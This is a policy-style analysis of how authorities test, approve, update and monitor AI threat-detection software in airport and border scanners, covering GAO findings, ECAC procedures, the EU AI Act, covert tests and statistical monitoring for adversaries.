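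None of the three concerns detection, so CBP could meet them all even if its officers and software missed every threat item in the scans. CBP doesn't report results for the second and third because current officials, according to GAO, are unsure how the agency originally meant to measure them. GAO recommended that CBP define all three and report on them, and DHS agreed, but doing so would not add a measure of detection.

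In fiscal year 2024, CBP officers referred almost 28,000 passenger vehicles and more than 15,000 commercial ones for further inspection based on scans taken before the vehicles reached the inspection booth. Between May 2024 and May 2025, these scanners contributed to 48 seizures from passenger vehicles and 34 from commercial ones. The two periods only partly overlap, but the figures suggest one seizure for every several hundred referrals. This ratio roughly measures the precision of the officers who read the images, not their detection rate.

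GAO reports that the current stand-alone systems cannot attach an officer's decision to a scan. Without that link, a tester cannot easily compare a detector's alarms with what officers decided and found. A common image viewer that CBP wants to buy could make this comparison easier.

Factory tests are not enough for the scanners themselves, either. Some of CBP's newly installed systems failed their acceptance tests because of heat, sand and wind that the factory tests had not covered. A detector trained and tested on scans from a mild site could have similar trouble.

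The main contrast with aviation is that the TSA and European authorities test equipment against a required detection rate before approving it, while CBP has announced no such rate for its algorithms. The contracts or the independent review may contain one.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to aviation security equipment indirectly. Section B of its Annex I lists the EU's main aviation security law, Regulation (EC) No 300/2008. The Act's detailed duties on high-risk AI do not apply directly to products under the laws in that section. Instead, Article 102 amends the aviation law so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts detailed rules on approving and using security equipment that contains AI.

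Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and protection, where appropriate, against attacks that include inputs designed to make a model err. A bag packed to evade a detector arguably counts as such an input. But a duty to take these requirements into account is weaker than a duty to comply with them, and a manufacturer has to meet them only once the Commission has written them into the aviation rules. The article also sets no detection rate and prescribes no adaptive test.

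Air cargo falls under the same aviation law, but customs scans of lorries and sea containers do not. Annex III of the Act separately lists high-risk uses, and its entries on border control concern people, not goods. A detector that looks only for contraband therefore seems not to be high-risk, but one that looks for people hidden in a lorry may be, because the list includes systems for detecting people in border control. An authority that adds this function to a contraband detector should check whether the legal duties change.

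In the United States, White House budget office memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers federal agencies' use of AI. It defines a system as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them and provide human oversight. A detector that clears scans without an officer seeing them comes closer to this definition than one that only marks areas for an officer to check. The memorandum sets no required detection rate, so the agency still has to decide what rate is acceptable.

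### Matching the evidence to the way of use

The less human review there is, the better the detector has to be. Rearranging the earlier formula for the probability of stopping a threat item shows by how much. If the authority wants to stop at least a share T of threat items, the detection rate has to satisfy

D ≥ (T − (1 − c)h) / (r − (1 − c)h)

As before, r is the probability that staff act on a correct alarm, h is the probability that an officer spots an item the detector missed, and c is the share of missed items whose scans no officer sees. The formula assumes that r is larger than (1 − c)h. The table uses invented values, with T at 80% and r at 95%.

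| Way of use | Detection rate needed if officers spot 60% of the missed items they see | Detection rate needed if they spot 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser, officers see every scan | 57% | 80% |
| Automatic clearing, officers see half of missed items | 77% | 82% |
| Image on alarm only | 84% | 84% |

Against an adversary, D should be the robust detection rate. The last column covers the case where a change that evades the detector also makes the item harder for officers to see. In that case, the adviser arrangement needs a detector almost as good as the one needed when officers see an image only after an alarm. An authority should therefore measure how many of the altered items officers can find without help before it accepts a weaker detector as an adviser.

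If the detector will advise officers, the authority needs to know its detection and false alarm rates with the intended scanner and threshold. It also needs a trial in which officers search the same bags with and without the detector's frames, because misplaced frames can distract them.

If a detector clears scans automatically, the authority should add an adaptive test that tries to get threat items cleared without an officer seeing the scan. The results should include a separate rate for each class of item. Random searches of cleared bags or vehicles should start on the first day of use, in case the test missed something.

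Image-on-alarm-only screening calls for the most demanding test, in which the simulated adversary has a copy of the software. The airport also needs a way to return to full viewing if someone discovers a weakness. This is hard once its image reviewers have moved to other work, so the airport should rehearse the change and keep enough trained staff.

One objection is that officers get tired and miss things too, so demanding this much evidence before removing them protects a safeguard that may be weak. The table partly supports this. If officers find only 20% of what the detector misses (h = 20%), removing them raises the required detection rate by just four points, and their time might be better spent on random searches. But if h is 60%, removing them raises the required rate by 27 points, which is a reason to measure h before removing officers rather than assume it is low.

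### Approving updates

After a software update, some of the evidence behind a detector's certification may no longer apply. ECAC handles this through a procedure called configuration change management. ECAC's 2022 letter *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)* tells Smiths Detection that a German test centre has reviewed the company's evidence for a change to a scanner. The centre had completed its full tests of the affected configurations between 2017 and 2020.

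ECAC's list of software for detecting prohibited items has already changed in a similar way. Between April and July 2026, the entry for Smiths Detection gained a second version of the algorithm, another scanner model and three more trays. ECAC dates one change to 20 May and marks it as not affecting detection. The entry also gives the date 28 July, without that mark. ECAC does not link either date to the new version of the algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell whether that version went through a full test.

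A document review may be enough for a new tray, but it is much less convincing for a retrained detector, because retraining can change the score of every scan, including scans unrelated to the reason for the update. The laboratory should at least run the old and new versions of the detector on the same stored scans.

If the old version finds 930 of 1,000 threat items and the new one finds 935, the new version may still miss 25 items that the old one found, while finding 30 that the old one missed. Those 25 items are the first place to look for a new weakness. The stored scans contain only changes that somebody has already thought of, so testing on them cannot replace a new adaptive search.

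Manufacturers can retrain a detector far faster than authorities can test and approve it. ECAC's *CEP test centres review testing activities and strengthen coordination for 2026 activities* (2026) reports more than 100 tests allocated in 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, with further allocations and requests for configuration changes pending. If every retrained detector had to wait for a full test, operators could spend months or years using a version with a known weakness.

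The case for a fixed standard is that everyone has to meet the same requirement and no one can replace the tested product with a different one. Fixed standards can still change as the threat changes, if old ones expire. ECAC notes that EU member states may not use equipment that meets only an expired standard. But a standard that changes every few years does little to stop an adversary from exploiting a newly discovered weakness.

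How fast to release an update depends on what it is for. Let g be the number of percentage points by which a good update would raise the detection rate, l the number by which a bad one would lower it, and q the chance that an update which passes a quick test is bad. Releasing the update early raises the detection rate on average if (1 − q)g > ql, or

q < g / (g + l)

Suppose an update that fixes a serious weakness would raise the detection rate by 20 points if it works and lower it by 20 if it is bad. Releasing it early raises the expected detection rate as long as q, the probability that the update is bad, is below 50%. For a routine update that would add one point but could still lose 20, q has to be below about 5%. A quick test is therefore enough for urgent repairs, but usually not for routine improvements.

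In 2016, the TSA put a new algorithm on a limited number of body scanners in response to a specific threat. After testing its effect on operations, the agency decided not to extend it to the rest. The documents on that decision are little help to someone facing a similar one today because, as GAO found, they do not explain how officials weighed the security benefit against the cost and disruption.

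A slow rollout also reduces the value of an update. TSA officials told GAO that they regard every airport as a possible entry point for a terrorist. If so, an adversary who can find out which airports still run the old version will go to one of them, so the update isn't fully effective until every scanner has it. One body-scanner upgrade took from October 2014 to September 2017 to reach every airport due to receive it.

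An operator can avoid much of the risk of an early release by running both versions and raising an alarm if either one does. Any item that the old version would have caught still raises an alarm, so the update cannot lower the detection rate. However, running both versions increases the false alarm rate. If each version has a false alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate will be between 5% and 10%, depending on how often they flag the same harmless bags. The operator can switch off the old version once the new one has passed the full test.

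## Evidence from detectors in use

An approval test measures a detector's performance once, on equipment in good condition. Records of live screening cover years of use, but nobody knows how many of the cleared bags and vehicles contained a threat item.

### Decline after approval

In 2015 and 2016, DHS took a sample of explosives trace detectors and bottled liquid scanners out of airports and tested them in the Transportation Security Laboratory. According to GAO, some units of both types no longer met their requirements because they detected certain explosives too rarely, raised too many false alarms, or both. One trace detector fell far short of the required detection rate. TSA officials blamed poor maintenance and said they had tightened their controls. GAO replied that TSA could not know how well those controls worked unless it tested units after installation. GAO does not report how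 many units were tested or how many failed, so its account does not show how common the decline is.

Routine airport checks are not designed to reveal this sort of decline. An officer tests a checked-baggage scanner by running a kit of objects of various densities through it and confirming that they appear correctly on the screen. GAO notes that a scanner can pass this test even after its ability to detect explosives has degraded.

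The devices that failed do not use learned detectors to interpret X-ray images, so their failure rate, which GAO did not publish, would not apply to such detectors. An unchanged detector normally gives the same scan the same score, but the scanner ages, and a weaker X-ray source or a failing sensor causes distribution shift in the images it supplies.

A hypothetical detector gives threats scores that average 3, with a standard deviation of 1, and raises an alarm above 1.645. If wear lowers every threat score by 0.5, the detection rate falls from 91% to 80%. A test object that used to score 4 now scores 3.5 and still raises an alarm, so a pass-fail check would miss the change. Recording the object's score each day would reveal it.

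Poor maintenance affects individual machines, whereas a software weakness affects every airport that runs the same version. An authority therefore has to sample many scanners to find wear, but it can look for software weaknesses on a single copy. Rerunning stored scans can confirm that the software is unchanged but cannot reveal wear, because the scans were made when the scanner was newer.

Officials ruled out live explosives in airports and told GAO that moving large machines to a laboratory is not feasible. GAO replied that the TSA could develop other measures.

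The TSA has since adopted a policy of reviewing each technology every two to three years, and GAO has closed its recommendation to develop such a process. If a fault is equally likely to begin at any time between reviews, an average of 12 to 18 months will pass before the next review, which may not find it.

GAO's recommendation to carry out the process remains open and "partially addressed". The TSA measures factors that contribute to detection, such as image quality, instead of detection itself. GAO praised the TSA's use of a national image quality standard for checked baggage scanners but doubted that the reviews collected enough data. In February 2026 the TSA said it had tested the image quality of body scanners in airports and had a plan for measuring decline in CT systems, but GAO still wants to see the results.

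The parcel scanners in GAO's *Air Cargo Security* have the same problem. A laboratory could degrade a scanner in steps and measure image quality and detection rate at each step. Airport staff could then use an image quality reading to estimate the detection rate. The laboratory would have to repeat the measurements after the detector was retrained, because poor images might affect the new version more or less than the old one.

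### What seizures at the border leave out

GAO reports 48 seizures from passenger vehicles and almost 28,000 referrals for CBP's low-energy portals. That is about one seizure for every 580 referrals, a ratio that does not measure the portals' detection rate.

The figure is unreliable even as a ratio, because the two periods overlap by only about five months. CBP was installing portals throughout, so the number of referrals in the later period may have been quite different.

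The detection rate cannot be calculated because nobody knows how many of the scanned vehicles carried contraband. If 60 did, the 48 seizures would mean that the inspections caught 80% of them, but if 480 did, the inspections caught 10%.

The seizures also reflect the work of officers, who read the images and decide which vehicles to refer. Diane Sabatino, a senior CBP official, told Congress in January 2026 that a number of algorithms on the southwest border were still "in training" (FedScoop, *CBP advancing use of scanning tech as ICE pulls some staffers away*). The seizure figures are therefore weak evidence, if any, of how well a learned detector works.

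Seizures can rise because more vehicles are scanned, even if detection doesn't improve. *Border Security* (Benedict, 2026), testimony by a GAO director, puts the share of passenger vehicles scanned at 2% in fiscal year 2020 and 8% in 2024. Sabatino put it at 13% in January 2026. If traffic, prevalence and the share of scanned carriers caught stayed the same, going from 8% to 13% would raise seizures by about 60%.

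They can also drop for reasons unrelated to detection. In fiscal year 2024, CBP's large scanners were available 90% of the time on average, and only about half met the 95% target. Some portals went unused because there were too few officers to read the images.

According to a CBP plan cited by GAO, more than 90% of drug seizures from 2017 to 2021 came from scanning about 2% of passenger vehicles. Officers had already picked out those vehicles for further inspection and had fewer chances to find drugs in the other 98%, so the figure doesn't show what share of smuggled drugs they found.

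The same selection makes it hard to compare old and new scanners, because most of the older ones examine vehicles that officers already suspect, while the new portals in front of the booths scan nearly every vehicle in the lane. From 2020 to 2024, CBP's large scanners were involved in more than 8,400 incidents in which officers found contraband or hidden people, or roughly 1,700 a year. The portals, including those for commercial vehicles, contributed to 82 seizures in about a year. Given the difference in which vehicles are scanned, the lower count does not show that the portals detect less.

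The weight of drugs seized is no better a measure than the number of seizures. The 48 seizures from passenger vehicles included more than 1,100 kilograms of drugs, and the 34 from commercial vehicles included more than 9,400 kilograms. A few large loads can dominate such totals, and the records still omit any drugs that got through.

Benedict reports that CBP plans to define performance indicators in new scanner contracts. These indicators would measure detection only if they included results from staged trials, in which testers drive vehicles with known contents through the portals.

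### Covert tests

In a covert test, auditors try to take simulated weapons or explosives through a live checkpoint and record whether anyone stops them. The auditors know what they are carrying, so they can count misses, which don't appear in seizure records.

The staff must not know that a test is under way. Defense Daily reports that TSA officials compromised 2006 tests of airport access controls by circulating the test method and a description of one tester. A high pass rate after such a warning would show only how staff behave when they expect a test.

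The detailed results are usually classified. International Airport Review repeats an ABC News report in which an unnamed source put the failure rate in one round at around 80%. This is weak evidence because neither the number of attempts nor the choice of items is public. If screening failed in 16 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from 56% to 94%. If it failed in 160 of 200, the interval would run from 74% to 85%.

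There is better evidence that the problem went beyond one round of tests. According to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, John Roth, then the DHS inspector general, told Congress that the TSA's internal tests had produced results similar to his own. Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening* says a later round found weaknesses in both the equipment and the officers' work. The earlier failures involved body scanners, though, so an operator cannot use them to estimate the detection rate of software that searches bags.

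A covert test measures the machine, the staff and the procedure together. Under image on alarm only, where staff see an image only if the detector alarms, the chance of stopping an item is the detection rate multiplied by the chance that staff act correctly on the alarm. If auditors are stopped 20% of the time, the detector might be finding 90% of the items while staff act correctly on 22% of its alarms, or it might be finding 21% while staff act correctly on 95%. The airport would need better alarm handling in the first case and a better detector in the second.

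Auditors can separate these explanations by matching each attempt to the scanner's log. The log should show whether the detector raised an alarm, whether an officer saw the image, and what the officer decided. With those records, each covert test also counts as a trial of the detector, and the usual rules for sample size apply.

Auditors also choose what to carry and how to pack it, so their results do not represent an average smuggler. The results do not represent the worst case either, because a team that must travel to airports can try far fewer arrangements than a simulated adversary in a laboratory.

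A dispute over covert tests in 2025 shows how secrecy can prevent others from checking how an agency responds to test results. CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report* says the inspector general finished a classified report late that year on covert tests that followed a change in checkpoint procedure. Senator Chuck Grassley said GAO had been unable to obtain the report. Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, had testified that DHS had implemented all the recommendations, but CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that a memo from the inspector general in March 2026 cast doubt on her claim. A second round of covert tests would be the most direct way to check whether the changes worked.

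### How officers respond to alarms and rare threats

An officer's response to an alarm depends partly on how often alarms are false. In the experiment by Huegli and colleagues, where misplaced frames led screeners to miss more items, 24% of images contained a threat item. At 10 threat items per million scans, an officer who views 200,000 images a year would see two threat items a year.

People generally miss more targets when the targets are rare, so a detection rate measured at 24% prevalence probably overstates what officers achieve at a checkpoint. How rarity changes the effect of misplaced frames is less clear. Officers who have learned that nearly all alarms are false may pay less attention to the frames, which would make them less likely to be misled but more likely to dismiss a correct alarm.

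Under "image on alarm only", about one image in 5,600 that officers see would contain a threat item at the rates used earlier, compared with one in 100,000 when they see every image. This 18-fold increase may help officers stay alert, but almost every alarm would still be false.

Threat image projection software inserts images of threat items into X-ray images, which gives airports a continuous record of how officers perform. But if it inserts items into 1% of images and real ones appear in 1 in 100,000, officers see 1,000 times as many projected items as real ones. The record therefore measures attention to targets that appear fairly often. Screeners surveyed by Riz à Porta and colleagues also reported that some projected items look wrong, so an officer may spot the fault instead of the item.

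The airport also needs to know when the software inserts the item. If the item is added after the detector has scored the scan, the record measures only the officer's performance. If it is added before, the detector may raise an alarm on it, and the record measures the performance of both. Under image on alarm only, inserting an item into an image already on an officer's screen cannot test whether the detector would have kept that image from the officer.

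### Frankfurt and Nashville

Frankfurt Airport uses software on more than 50 CT scanners across all its terminals to detect prohibited items. The airport's operator, Fraport, announced this in January 2026 after what it called extensive testing supported by the European Union, according to Passenger Terminal Today. The announcement gives no performance figures. Staff make the final decisions, but the announcement does not specify whether they look at every image or only at those that trigger an alarm.

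The TSA and the Transportation Security Laboratory have tried "image on alarm only" at a live checkpoint in Nashville, according to the software vendor SeeTrue (2026). SeeTrue calls the trial a "field operational assessment" of its software with a CT scanner. It says the software had already done well in laboratory evaluations, which began after the laboratory selected it in May 2023, and that an earlier demonstration took place at an airport in Las Vegas. In its press release, SeeTrue gives no results and does not say whether officers also checked images without alarms as a precaution.

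Neither the German authorities nor the TSA appears to have published performance results for these deployments. The two announcements show that the software can run in a working airport and that the authorities trusted it enough to try it, but they do not establish its detection rate or its robustness to adversarial attack.

Even full records from an airport as large as Frankfurt would provide far more information about false alarms than about misses. Suppose 50 scanners handle 100,000 trays a day, only one of which contains a threat item, and the false alarm rate is 5%. The airport would then have about 5,000 false alarms a day, give or take 70 by chance. A rise to 5.5% would add 500 false alarms a day and be obvious within a day.

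A fall in the detection rate from 90% to 45% would be much harder to notice. If staff acted on every correct alarm, the expected number of items found over 30 days would drop from 27 to 13.5. That might look suspicious, but it could also mean that fewer people were carrying threat items.

Any change in results at Frankfurt after the software arrived could also have come from the new security lanes and CT scanners that Fraport has installed since it took over managing security checks.

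A fairer comparison would switch the software on in randomly chosen lanes on randomly chosen days. With the same invented traffic, an airport would need about 1,330 threat items in each group of lanes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 90% detection rate from an 80% one. Threat items are so rare that collecting that many would take more than seven years. Covert tests could supply the same number of known threat items much sooner.

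### Monitoring for an adversary who adapts

An adversary who evades a detector triggers no alarm, so monitoring has to include scans the detector cleared. The simplest method is to search a random sample of cleared bags or vehicles. If a share m of cleared bags or vehicles contain a threat item and searches never miss one, the operator needs about 3/m searches for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

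| Missed items per million cleared scans | Random searches needed | Time at 1,000 searches a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000,000 | 8 years |
| 10 | 300,000 | 10 months |
| 100 | 30,000 | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |

Random searches could uncover a method that many smugglers have copied, but they would almost certainly miss a single attack. They are more useful at borders than at airports, because contraband is probably more common at borders than bombs are at airports, and the same smugglers may return. Searches also have to be thorough, because a quick look may miss a well-hidden item for much the same reason the detector did.

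Operators can also watch for drift in the detector's scores. If the typical score of cleared scans rises or falls at one scanner but not at the others, the cause is probably that machine. If it changes at all scanners at once, a software update or a change in what people pack is more likely. Either pattern is a reason to measure the detection rate again with staged items.

Drift in the overall scores is a poor sign of an adversary, because an adversary sends too few bags to shift them. In the invented example with a threshold of 1.645, about 24,000 of every million harmless scans score within 0.2 below the threshold, so ten evasive bags in that range would not be noticeable.

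Grouping the scores by sender works better. Someone who tests a detector by sending one parcel after another may produce several near misses, while a harmless shipper with 20 independent consignments has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting five or more scores in that narrow band. Some honest shippers will still get that many, especially those who always send the same awkward goods, so the pattern justifies a search but not an accusation. Grouping also depends on knowing who sent each item, which is easier for cargo than for airport trays, and it fails if the adversary keeps changing names.

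CBP has sought a software platform that would collect vehicle scans from different makes of scanner and automatically match them with cargo manifests. GAO reports that the first call for bids closed in January 2025. If the platform also stored detector scores and search results, CBP could look for repeated near misses and for cleared scans that do not fit the declared cargo.

Logged overrides provide more direct evidence. An override occurs when an officer dismisses an alarm, or searches a bag or vehicle that raised none. If an officer finds a threat item in a bag the detector cleared, testers should get the scan the same day. Several similar finds could mean that a method of evasion is spreading. Where officers see images only after an alarm ("image on alarm only"), such finds can come only from random searches or other information.

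Dismissed alarms need checking too. If officers dismiss 4,900 alarms a day, a supervisor could search 49 of those bags at random. If two months of searches, covering about 2,900 bags, found no threat items, the operator could be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of dismissed alarms involved one. At 4,900 dismissals a day, that limit could still mean nearly five missed items a day, so the operator would also need covert tests of how staff handle correct alarms.

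An operator that keeps cleared scans can search them after a new method of evasion is discovered. The developer can retrain the detector to recognise the method and run it over the stored scans. At an airport, the bags will already have left, but the results may show when the method first appeared and at how many checkpoints. At a border, officers may also be able to identify the shipper and search the next consignment.
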